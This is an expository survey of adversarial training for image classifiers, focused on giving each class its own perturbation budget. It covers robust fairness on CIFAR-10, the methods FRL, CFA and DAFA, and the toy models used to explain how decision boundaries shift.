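# Class-Specific Perturbation Budgets in Adversarial Training

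## What does it mean to give each class its own perturbation budget?

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, to keep its answer the same when someone maliciously makes small changes to an image. During training, a simulated attacker alters every image, and the network learns from the altered versions. The perturbation budget is the limit on how large these alterations can be. Most work on adversarial training sets a single budget for the whole dataset, but since 2021 several research groups have set one for each class, so that the simulated attacker may alter a picture of a cat more, or less, than a picture of a car.

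### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would not notice, yet the classifier gives it a different label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that "imperceptibly similar" is hard to turn into a usable definition, so researchers normally require the altered image to lie within a distance ε of the original. For images, the usual distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual limit for small colour photographs is ε = 8/255. The attacker may therefore change every colour value at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction.

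An ordinary network has no defence against changes of this size. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained an 18-layer network in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified 1.8% to 11.3% of unaltered test images, depending on the class. Under an attack of at most 8/255, it misclassified every test image.

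The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The network is $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. The loss $\mathcal{L}$, normally cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner max finds the permitted change to each image that makes the loss as large as possible, and the outer min chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average. The ε in this formula is the training radius,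 which papers also call the perturbation budget, the perturbation margin or the adversarial margin.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximate attack. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the radius and computes how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back whenever it has strayed outside the radius:

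$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

In this update rule, α is the step size, $t$ counts the steps and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ is the clipping. After several steps, the training procedure replaces the original image with the altered one and updates the network's parameters as usual. Mądry and colleagues present the formula as attractive because if the loss is small for every permitted δ, no permitted attack can fool the network, though this guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than ε.

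Zhang and colleagues were concerned with the price of this protection. They give a toy case in which points lie on a line from 0 to 1 and the correct label flips at every interval of length ε. A classifier that gets every point right has an error of 0% on unaltered points, but an attacker can push each of those points across a flip, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse. Between these two, accuracy and robustness pull in opposite directions. Their method, TRADES, therefore gives each its own term. In the notation that later papers use, it minimizes

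$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. The second penalizes any difference between the network's predictions for the original and altered images. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This term does not use the correct label, so the simulated attacker looks for the change that disturbs the prediction most, whether or not the original prediction was right. The regularization strength β, commonly 6, sets the weight of this penalty relative to the clean loss.

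### Why one budget serves some classes badly

Three error rates describe how such a network performs. Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that it misclassifies. Robust error is the share that it misclassifies when an attacker may alter them, and it includes every input that was wrong already. Zhang and colleagues call the difference boundary error: the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly when clean but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Hence

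$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error},$$

and the identity holds for each class separately as well as for the whole dataset. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are what remains when one subtracts the corresponding error from 100%.

Xu and colleagues trained the same 18-layer architecture again, this time adversarially with PGD, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Over all ten classes its clean error was 15.5% and its robust error 56.4%. The averages hide a wide spread. CIFAR-10 has equally many pictures of cats and of cars, but the two classes came out like this (the boundary errors follow by subtraction):

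| Class | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 34.8% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Car | 6.1% | 28.2% | 34.3% |

The paper's running text gives slightly lower figures for cats, 32.8% clean and 82.4% robust error, but the difference is not substantial. Cats are a hard class here and cars an easy one, meaning that the trained network does worse on cats and better on cars than on other classes. The difference in clean error accounts for 28.7 of the 48.4 points between the two robust errors, so more than half of the gap exists without any attack. The boundary errors understate how vulnerable cats are, because the network already misclassifies more of them without an attack. Among the images that the network classifies correctly when clean, the attack flips about 73% of the cats and 30% of the cars.

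Ordinary training does not produce a gap of this size. The normally trained network had a clean error of 11.3% on cats and 1.8% on cars. Adversarial training raised clean error more for cats (23.5 points) than for cars (4.3 points), and it lowered robust error less for cats (17.3 points) than for cars (65.7 points). A larger network, WRN28, showed the same pattern, with robust errors of 77.2% on cats and 29.3% on cars.

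Xu and colleagues named this the robust fairness problem. It matters in practice because an attacker can choose which class to target. A network with tolerable average robust accuracy may still be easy to fool on one class, such as a particular traffic sign. The literature therefore reports worst-class robust accuracy, the lowest robust accuracy of any class, alongside the average. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, still describe the problem as unsolved.

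### Three settings that can differ by class

Zhao and colleagues call it the most straightforward remedy to give classes different loss weights or different radii. The regularization strength of TRADES can vary in the same way. With $K$ classes and $n$ training images, an objective that allows all three reads

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\Big[w_k\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i),k\big)+\beta_k\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon_k}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

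The inner sum runs over the images of class $k$. The formula reduces to TRADES when every $w_k$ is 1, every $\beta_k$ is β and every $\epsilon_k$ is ε. The published methods vary different parts of the formula. Fair Robust Learning, by Xu and colleagues, adjusts loss weights and radii. CFA (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training), by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), adjusts radii and regularization strengths. DAFA (distance-aware fair adversarial training), by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), adjusts the weight of the clean loss together with the radius.

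The loss weight $w_k$ determines the penalty for a mistake on an unaltered image of class $k$. Raising it for cats pushes the network to label clean cats correctly, at the expense of whatever competes with them. The regularization strength $\beta_k$ determines the penalty when an attack disturbs the prediction for an image of that class. Doubling both $w_k$ and $\beta_k$ has the same effect on the objective as including each image of the class twice, while doubling only $\beta_k$ shifts the balance within the class from accuracy towards stability.

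The class budget $\epsilon_k$, by contrast, limits how far the attacker can alter an image during training. Suppose the budget is 10/255 for cats and 8/255 for everything else. The attacker can then change a colour value of 120 to anything between 110 and 130 in a picture of a cat, but only between 112 and 128 in a picture of a car. No weight on the loss can make up for perturbations the attacker was not allowed to try. However, for a given network, an attacker with a larger budget can disturb the prediction at least as much as before, so raising $\epsilon_k$ also tends to increase the class's penalty, even when $\beta_k$ stays fixed.

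### The training radius is not the test radius

A class budget is a setting of the training procedure and is not part of the finished network. Training images are labeled, so when an image is labeled as a cat, the procedure can look up the budget for cats. In use, the network has to predict the label, so it could not apply a cat budget even if it had one. The trained network uses a single set of parameters for all classes.

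Evaluators then choose a test radius, the largest change the attacker may make during testing. It is normally the same for every class, and for CIFAR-10 it is normally 8/255. Wei and colleagues, for example, trained eight networks with radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked all of them at 8/255. If cats have a training budget of 6/255, the attacker may still change them by 8/255 in the test, which is more than any change used on cats in training. The network may also misclassify cats changed by less than 6/255, or correctly classify cats changed by more. This is because the boundary between cats and dogs depends on the altered dogs as well as the altered cats, and a network that has learned to resist attacks on the other nine classes may carry some of that resistance over to cats, though only experiments can show how much.

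The test radius is only half of an evaluation, since robust accuracy also depends on the attack. In principle an image counts as robust only if no permitted change fools the network. In practice an attack either finds such a change or gives up, and a weak attack gives up too early. Measured robust accuracy is thus an upper limit on the true value. Three attacks matter in this literature:

- PGD, the step-by-step procedure described above, which the evaluator runs with a chosen number of steps and restarts.
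- AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks: two automatic variants of PGD, one that searches for the smallest change that alters the label (FAB), and one that needs no gradients (Square Attack). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic convergence checks and the diversity of its attacks.
- A³, or Adaptive Auto Attack, by Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. It records which starting directions worked against the network at hand, reuses them, and drops the images that resist so as to spend its effort on the rest.

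Liu and colleagues ran PGD, AutoAttack and A³ on the same published networks. A network trained with TRADES had a robust accuracy of 54.02% under PGD, 53.08% under AutoAttack and 53.01% under A³. For a network trained with another defence, MMA, the figures were 47.78%, 41.51% and 41.27%. A third defence scored 52.77% under PGD and 1.35% under AutoAttack. PGD overstated robustness by about one point for the TRADES network and by more than fifty for the third defence, so no fixed correction can convert a PGD score into an AutoAttack score.

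In the work on class budgets, Xu and colleagues evaluated with PGD, Wei and colleagues with AutoAttack, and Lee and colleagues with A³. AutoAttack and A³ usually agree closely, to within 0.1 points on average over nearly 50 networks, but those scores cover all classes together. The groups also differ in how they trained and at which point in training they took their measurements, so worst-class figures from different papers are not directly comparable. The most reliable comparisons are those in which one group trained several methods and tested them all with the same attack.

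### Larger or smaller for the hard classes?

To help a hard class such as cats, some published methods give it a larger perturbation budget and others a smaller one. Fair Robust Learning and DAFA enlarge the budget of hard classes. Lee and colleagues argue that a network that must predict "cat" over a wider region around each cat will move its decision boundary away from the cats, towards the neighbouring classes. CFA gives hard classes a smaller budget than easy ones. Wei and colleagues argue that a strong attack during training considerably reduces a hard class's clean accuracy and adds little robustness.

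All three groups report better worst-class robust accuracy than the baselines they started from, and all three tested every class at the same radius. Wei and colleagues think the opposite approach, using a larger radius for hard classes, works mainly by reducing robust overfitting, in which test robust accuracy falls late in training while training robust accuracy keeps rising. In their view, it does not raise the best test robust accuracy those classes reach during training.

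## What happens to hard and easy classes when one radius is raised for all?

The simplest way to learn how classes respond to attack strength is to train several networks, each with a single radius for all classes, and compare them class by class. A network that withstands every attack at 12/255 also withstands every attack at 8/255, because any change within 8/255 is also within 12/255. *CAT* (2020), a paper on adapting the attack to each image, points out that this makes a larger radius safe for every class only if training brings robust error close to zero. That can happen on training images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with a large radius made almost no errors on them under any smaller attack, but its performance dropped more on new images than that of networks trained with smaller radii.

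Averages over all classes hardly show the effect of raising the radius. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) raised the training radius from 8/255 to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, kept the test radius at 8/255, and found only a marginal improvement in robust accuracy.

### Eight networks tested at 8/255

The main class-level evidence comes from eight CIFAR-10 networks that Wei and colleagues trained with radii from 2/255 to 16/255. Training ran for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), and robust accuracy on test images peaked around epoch 100. They averaged each class's robust accuracy over epochs 101 to 120, near the peak, and again over epochs 181 to 200. Averaging matters because, near the peak, the worst class's robust accuracy often changed by almost 10 points from one epoch to the next, while overall robust accuracy changed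 by less than 1 point.

When robust accuracy was near its peak in training, the easy classes gained robust accuracy as the radius grew over the whole range, but the hard classes, especially birds, cats and deer, lost it when the radius rose above 8/255. By the end of training, every class gained as the radius grew. The overall results are consistent with this, since networks trained above 8/255 did better than the 8/255 network at the last epoch, but their best robust accuracy was not much higher.

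Wei and colleagues present these results as curves without a table, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. They do not discuss the hard-class curves below 8/255, although CFA trains hard classes in that range. Their only comment on small radii is that overall accuracy is lower there because the training attack is too weak. The hard classes' loss above 8/255 does not imply a gain below it, since they may do best when the training radius equals the test radius.

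Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment with TRADES, raising the regularization strength β from 1 to 8 for all classes. Around epochs 151 to 170, where TRADES performed best, a larger β made the easy classes more robust and reduced their clean accuracy only slightly. Birds, cats and deer lost a lot of clean accuracy and gained only a little robust accuracy. Unlike a radius above 8/255, however, a larger β did not make these hard classes less robust.

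### Does a larger radius reduce robust overfitting?

Wei and colleagues explain the difference between the two stages of training by robust overfitting, the late fall in test robust accuracy. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented this fall on four image datasets. It also found that early stopping, keeping the network from before the fall, could match the gains of nearly every recent improvement to adversarial training. In the sweep, a larger radius lowered the hard classes' peak accuracy and raised their final accuracy, so they lost less after the peak. The sweep did not test the cause of this smaller loss, and the larger radius may only have slowed the network's progress towards the same decline.

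Other experiments found more overfitting at larger radii. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with radii from 0 to 10/255 and found that robust overfitting was absent at small radii and dominant at large ones. However, they tested each network at its own training radius, while Wei and colleagues tested every network in their sweep at 8/255. A network can lose a lot of accuracy against attacks of radius 10/255 late in training and still keep most of its accuracy against attacks of radius 8/255, so the two results are compatible.

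Wei, Guo and Wang, three of the four people who developed CFA, later qualified the explanation in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). They report that for radii up to 8/255, robust overfitting gets worse as the radius grows. They attribute this to features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help the network tell a car from a bird, but they also raise the car's score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can lower it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. It then does worse on new images. A larger radius makes the loss harder to reduce, and the network becomes more likely to drop the shared features. The claim that a larger radius reduces overfitting therefore applies to training radii above 8/255 and a test radius fixed at 8/255.

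Wei and colleagues base their explanation of Fair Robust Learning (FRL) on this claim, but their own AutoAttack results only partly support it. If FRL only reduced overfitting, it would have no advantage over TRADES at the best checkpoint, the saved network with the best results, but would have one at the last. Most of the advantage was already present at the best checkpoint, where FRL had a worst-class robust accuracy of 25.4%, against 21.7% for TRADES. At the last checkpoint, the figures were 23.1% and 18.5%. The explanation fits better when both methods use weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's parameters over training. FRL's advantage was then 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and 3.8 at the last. FRL also changes the loss weights of the classes, so these differences do not isolate the effect of its radii.

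### The gap between classes

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, measured how far the classes drift apart as the shared radius grows. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using radii of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Their measure of unfairness is the variance of robust accuracy across classes:

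$$\mathrm{VCRA}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k-\bar r\big)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the robust accuracy of class $k$ and $\bar r$ is the average over the $K$ classes. Both the average and the variance rose with the radius. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacked at 16/255 with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, the average rose from 29.0% at the smallest training radius to 42.9% at the largest. The variance rose from 0.0190 to 0.0352, so the standard deviation rose from about 14 percentage points to about 19.

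Variance is hard to interpret when accuracy is very low. Under 20 steps of PGD, the same networks had an average robust accuracy of 3.5% at the smallest radius and 22.5% at the largest, and the standard deviation rose from about 3 to 11 points. When the average is only 3.5%, no class can be far below it, so the spread has to be small. As a fraction of the average, the standard deviation fell from about 0.9 to 0.5.

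The accuracies of single classes are more informative. Ma and colleagues give them for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, again under FGSM at 16/255:

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

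Robust accuracy fell for cats and deer while it rose 28 points for ships. Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "sacrifices" the vulnerable classes to improve the average. The decline also began earlier than in the sweep by Wei and colleagues, where hard classes lost robust accuracy once the training radius exceeded the test radius. Here, cats did worse with a training radius of 8/255 than with 4/255, even though the test attack was as large as 16/255.

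I would be tempted to read this as support for small radii, were it not for the attack.

FGSM takes a single step and misses many changes that would fool the network. The network trained at 4/255 averaged 28.9% robust accuracy under FGSM but 3.3% under 20 steps of PGD, so its 12.0% on cats is almost certainly too high. Against a stronger attack, the decline for cats might shrink or even reverse. The paper also gives no error bars, and the 4.2-point drop for cats is smaller than the epoch-to-epoch swings that Wei and colleagues saw in their worst class.

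Ma and colleagues keep the shared radius and add a penalty on the variance of the classes' losses to narrow the gap. At a training radius of 16/255, the penalty reduced the variance under FGSM from 0.0352 to 0.0332 for the 18-layer network, a small change compared with the effect of the radius.

*Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models* (Ahn, undated, hosted by Brown University) repeated the sweep on CIFAR-100. Ahn trained a small 9-layer network at seven radii from 1/255 to 16/255, using both PGD training and TRADES, and tested it with PGD attacks at the usual radius of 8/255. Overall robust accuracy rose up to a training radius of 8/255, then levelled off with PGD training and fell with TRADES, while the spread between classes kept growing. Chairs, an easy class, gained robust accuracy up to a radius of 6/255 and kept nearly all their clean accuracy. Foxes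 stayed below 5% robust accuracy at every radius, and with PGD training their clean accuracy fell below 20% as the radius grew. These results confirm that the gap widens but can't show whether hard classes become less robust, because foxes had almost no robust accuracy to lose.

### The toy model behind the smaller radius

Wei and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why strong attacks are bad for hard classes. Their model has an easy class, $y=+1$, and a hard class, $y=-1$, which occur equally often. Each input has one robust feature and $d$ weak ones. The robust feature $x_1$ is either +1 or −1, and it matches the label with probability $p_y$, which is higher for the easy class. Each weak feature is a normal random variable with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where η is a small positive number, so it leans only slightly towards the right label. The classifier adds up the evidence:

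$$f_w(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(x_1+\frac{x_2+\dots+x_{d+1}}{w}\Big)$$

A larger $w$ makes it rely more on the robust feature. The attacker cannot flip $x_1$ but can shift every weak feature by up to ε. At the test radius of 2η, this moves the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the weak features now favour the wrong label. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the robust accuracy of class $y$ is

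$$R_y(w)=p_y\,\Phi\Big(\frac{w-d\eta}{\sqrt d}\Big)+(1-p_y)\,\Phi\Big(\frac{-w-d\eta}{\sqrt d}\Big)$$

and replacing $-d\eta$ with $d\eta$ gives the clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues prove four theorems:

1. For every $w$, the easy class has higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than the hard class.
2. For training radii from 0 to η, the best $w$ increases with the radius. It equals $\frac{1}{2(\eta-\epsilon)}\ln\frac{p}{2-p}$, where $p=p_{+1}+p_{-1}$.
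3. The clean accuracy of class $y$ peaks at $w=\frac{1}{2\eta}\ln\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$, which is smaller for the hard class. As the attack gets stronger, the hard class therefore starts to lose clean accuracy first.
4. Beyond the easy class's peak, a further increase in $w$ costs the hard class more clean accuracy than the easy one. At any $w$, an increase raises the robust accuracy of both classes, but that of the hard class by less.

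Wei and colleagues illustrate the model with a single weak feature, match probabilities of 0.85 and 0.70, η = 0.4 and a variance of 0.6. Putting these values into the formulas, adjusted for the variance, shows what a stronger attack does:

| | No attack in training | Training radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy class, clean accuracy | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Hard class, clean accuracy | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Easy class, robust accuracy | 64.6% | 82.5% |
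| Hard class, robust accuracy | 53.9% | 67.9% |

The hard class loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy and gains 14.0 points of robust accuracy, while the easy class gains 17.9 points of robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. This resembles the β sweep, in which the hard classes also lost more clean accuracy and gained less robust accuracy. But the model does not reproduce the drop in robust accuracy for birds, cats and deer above 8/255, since under Theorem 4 the hard class always gains. Theorem 2 also covers training radii only up to η, half the test radius. For a test at 8/255, that would correspond to 4/255, well below the range in which the drop appeared.

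The formulas also differ from real networks in giving both classes the same boundary error, because the gap between the classes is always the same for clean and robust accuracy (14.5 points in the right-hand column). In the CIFAR-10 network of Xu and colleagues, the boundary error was almost 20 points higher for cats than for cars.

Ma and colleagues analyse a different model, in which the hard class does lose robust accuracy. Both classes are clouds of normally distributed points with means on opposite sides of zero, and a linear classifier separates them. They prove that the variance of robust accuracy across the two classes increases with the training radius, provided that the hard class is at least as spread out as the easy one and the training radius does not exceed the test radius. If both classes have standard deviation σ, their robust errors simplify to

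$$\Phi\Big(-\frac{\sqrt d\,(\mu_++\mu_--2\epsilon_{\text{test}})}{2\sigma}\;\mp\;\frac{C\sigma}{d^{3/2}(\mu_++\mu_--2\epsilon_{\text{train}})}\Big)$$

with the minus sign for the easy class and the plus sign for the hard one. Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the distances of the two means from zero in each of the $d$ dimensions, and $C$ is a positive constant. The training radius appears only in the second fraction. Raising it makes that fraction larger, which lowers the easy class's error and raises the hard class's error. The classifier gives up some of the hard class to protect the easy one.

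If the spreads are equal, however, the two classes differ only in how often they occur, and $C$ is positive only if the easy class is more common. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so this case cannot explain the results for cats. The case in which the hard class is more spread out fits them better.

The two models therefore give opposite predictions about whether a stronger shared attack makes the hard class more or less robust. Neither has a separate radius for each class. In the model of Wei and colleagues, both classes share a single $w$, and weakening the attack for both would lower the hard class's robust accuracy. Their theorems do not prove that shrinking only the hard class's radius would help it. Experiments with a shared radius cannot isolate the effect of one class's radius either. When cats lose robust accuracy at 12/255, the cause may be the stronger attack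 on cats, or it may equally be the stronger attack on dogs and deer, which pushes the decision boundary towards the cats.

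## What happens when only one class's radius changes?

To tell these two causes apart, we have to change the radius of one class and leave the others alone. Lee and colleagues analyze this case in a simple mathematical model, and both they and Xu and colleagues tried unequal radii on CIFAR-10. In both the model and the experiments, the class with the larger training radius becomes more robust, and in the model the other class does worse as a result.

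### How the boundary moves

The model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has $d$ normally distributed features with variance 1 and mean η in class +1 or −η in class −1. A linear classifier averages the features and compares the result with a threshold, the decision boundary. Without an attack, the best boundary is 0 because the two classes are symmetric about 0.

During training, the attacker may change each feature by up to $\epsilon_+$ in class +1 and up to $\epsilon_-$ in class −1. Against this classifier the most harmful change is always to push every feature the full distance towards the other class. Adversarial training therefore amounts to ordinary training on two clouds of points whose centres have moved to $\eta-\epsilon_+$ and $-(\eta-\epsilon_-)$. Since both clouds have the same spread, the best boundary lies midway between the moved centres:

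$$b=\frac{(\eta-\epsilon_+)-(\eta-\epsilon_-)}{2}=\frac{\epsilon_--\epsilon_+}{2}$$

If class +1 has the larger radius, $b$ is negative, so the boundary moves towards class −1 and the region classified as +1 grows. Lee and colleagues state in their main text that the shift equals the full difference between the radii, but their proof gives half that difference.

At test time, the attacker has the same radius $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ for both classes. With Φ as before, the robust errors are

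$$R_{\pm}=\Phi\Big(-\sqrt d\,\Big(\eta-\epsilon_{\text{test}}\pm\frac{\epsilon_+-\epsilon_-}{2}\Big)\Big)$$

with the plus sign for class +1. Setting $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ to zero gives the clean errors, which are the subject of Theorem 3 in Lee and colleagues. The wording of that theorem is the wrong way round. It announces a higher clean error for the class with the larger radius, while the inequality printed beneath it, the proof and the discussion that follows all give that class a lower one. The inequality and the proof are correct. A corollary extends the result to robust error at a shared test radius.

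Take a single feature, with means of +2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The test radius is 0.5. If training uses a radius of 1.0 for the first class and 0.5 for the second, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.25:

| | Equal training radii | Training radii 1.0 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First class, robust error | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Second class, robust error | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Average robust error | 6.7% | 7.3% |

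The second class loses more than the first gains, because the boundary has moved into a region where the second class has many points and the first has few. Clean error follows the same pattern, falling from 2.3% to 1.2% in the first class and rising from 2.3% to 4.0% in the second.

Here the boundary's position depends only on the difference between the two radii. Radii of 0.75 and 0.25 would put it in the same place, and raising both radii by the same amount would not move it. If the same holds for images, enlarging the budget for cats has the same effect as shrinking the budget for dogs, and enlarging both equally leaves the boundary where it was. Giving cats a smaller budget than dogs, as CFA does when cats are the harder class, would enlarge the region classified as dog.

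### When one class is harder

The two classes in Theorem 3 have the same spread, so neither is harder. Equal radii therefore give them equal errors, and unequal radii create a gap. Xu and colleagues use a similar model in which one class is more spread out and therefore harder. They prove that training both classes with the same radius moves the boundary towards the hard class, which raises its clean error and lowers that of the easy class. Their model keeps the two radii equal, but the mathematics doesn't require this.

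Suppose the hard class has mean +2 and standard deviation 2, and the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1. The best boundary without an attack is −0.34, on the easy class's side, and a shared radius of 0.5 moves it to −0.08. The next table keeps the easy class's training radius and the test radius at 0.5 and changes only the training radius of the hard class:

| Training radius of the hard class | Boundary | Hard class, robust error | Easy class, robust error | Average |
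|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 23.2% | 6.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 21.5% | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| 1.0 | −0.18 | 20.0% | 9.4% | 14.7% |

A larger radius still helps the hard class and a smaller one still hurts it, but raising the radius from 0.5 to 1.0 moves the boundary by only 0.10, compared with 0.25 when the classes had equal spreads. The larger radius also brings the two clouds closer together, which makes the best boundary favour the compact class more and cancels more than half of the shift.

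The average worsens only slightly in this example. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) describes a related effect in a two-class model with unequal variances. A constraint that evens out the two groups' errors pushes the boundary towards the group with the smaller variance, where the points are dense. This reduces the average distance from the points to the boundary, so the classifier is less robust to attacks overall. A larger radius for the hard class pushes the boundary the same way, so it should also reduce average robustness somewhat.

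With unequal spreads, raising the hard class's radius moves the boundary away from that class only while the classifier gets more than half of the class's attacked training points right. Past that point, the centre of the attacked points lies on the wrong side of the boundary. A larger radius then leaves fewer hard-class points near the boundary, and the classifier lowers its total error by misclassifying more of the hard class. For example, a shared radius of 1.5 puts the boundary at 0.68, beyond the hard class's shifted centre of 0.5, and 54% of the attacked hard-class points are on the wrong side. Raising only the hard class's radius to 1.8 moves the boundary to 0.70, further into the hard class.

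Theorem 3 excludes this case because a boundary midway between two centres can never lie beyond one of them. It is harder to tell whether real hard classes come near the limit. The 18-layer network of Xu and colleagues misclassified well over half of the attacked cat images in the test set. But the training images determine where the boundary goes, and networks usually do much better on those, especially late in training.

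### Birds against cats

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on the two-class problem of telling birds from cats, both hard classes in the full CIFAR-10 dataset. They trained three networks with TRADES, varying the training radii of the two classes, and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at 6/255.

When the training radii were equal, the classes performed similarly. When they were unequal, the class with the larger radius had higher clean and robust accuracy. The paper presents the accuracies in a chart and discusses only which class had the higher accuracy, not the size of the difference.

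This is the cleanest available test of the theorem, because there is only one boundary and one neighbour that can gain or lose when it moves. It is also evidence that the effect does not depend on the exact loss in the proof. The theorem assumes that training minimizes classification errors on attacked points, which requires the correct labels, but the TRADES penalty does not use them. The higher clean accuracy suggests that the larger radius mostly extended the region of right answers, although it could in principle have made the network's wrong answers on birds as stable as its right ones.

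The experiment cannot separate the effect of raising one class's radius from that of lowering the other's. These are equivalent under the theorem, but they may not be in a deep network, because a larger radius makes the training problem harder and a smaller one makes it easier. The experiment also involves only two classes, so it does not show what happens when a class has several neighbours, each with its own radius.

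### Deer among ten classes

Xu and colleagues changed the treatment of one class, deer, in the full ten-class problem. In their ordinary PGD-trained network, deer had a clean error of 20.8% and a robust error of 74.7%. The difference, a boundary error of 53.9%, was the highest of the ten classes and six points above that of cats. Most of the robust error for deer therefore came from the attack rather than from mistakes on clean images.

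One group of networks was trained with the weight on deer's boundary loss set between 1 and 4.5 times that of the other classes. The other group was trained with deer's training radius set between 1 and 2.5 times the original. If the original was the usual 8/255, the largest radius was 20/255. The settings for the other nine classes stayed fixed in both groups.

A larger weight on the deer class lowered its boundary error but raised its clean error. Xu and colleagues conclude that weighting only trades one kind of error for the other within a class, and does not make the class more robust relative to the rest. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that even a large weight is not enough to reduce the boundary error. The two descriptions don't quite match, but the extra weight doesn't solve the problem of deer in either.

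The trade is possible because boundary error excludes images that the network misclassifies before the attack. A deer labeled as a horse both before and after the attack adds to clean error but not to boundary error. Fair Robust Learning, like TRADES, tries to reduce boundary error by penalizing changes in the prediction, and this penalty is also close to zero for a deer that the network confidently and consistently labels as a horse. If the penalty is weighted heavily, the network can reduce its loss by making such stable mistakes.

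A larger radius lowered both the boundary error and the robust error of deer without raising their clean error. This fits the boundary-shift argument better than a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which should have raised clean error. If the larger radius also moves the boundaries towards horses, birds and other neighbouring classes, the network will classify more inputs as deer, which can offset the loss in clean accuracy.

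Xu and colleagues plot the results for deer only, so the experiment doesn't show which other classes became less robust or by how much. In the two-class model, the neighbour's robust error always rises when its own radius stays fixed. Among ten classes, the increase could fall on one close neighbour or be spread thinly over several, and a method that aims to improve the worst class has to avoid making another class the new worst. Deer may also have been a favourable choice, since their clean accuracy was much better than that of cats.

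### Where deep networks may depart from the model

The boundary-shift argument assumes that the classifier can fit the shifted data as well as any linear boundary can, which a deep network is not guaranteed to do. The network needs a more complicated boundary to separate images that an attacker has altered by 16/255 than by 8/255. It may lack the capacity to learn one, or may learn one that works only on the training images. Xu and colleagues warn that a large radius can degrade clean accuracy on new images. If the network misclassifies most of a class's attacked images during training, a larger radius may push it toward a boundary that sacrifices that class, much as in the example with unequal spreads.

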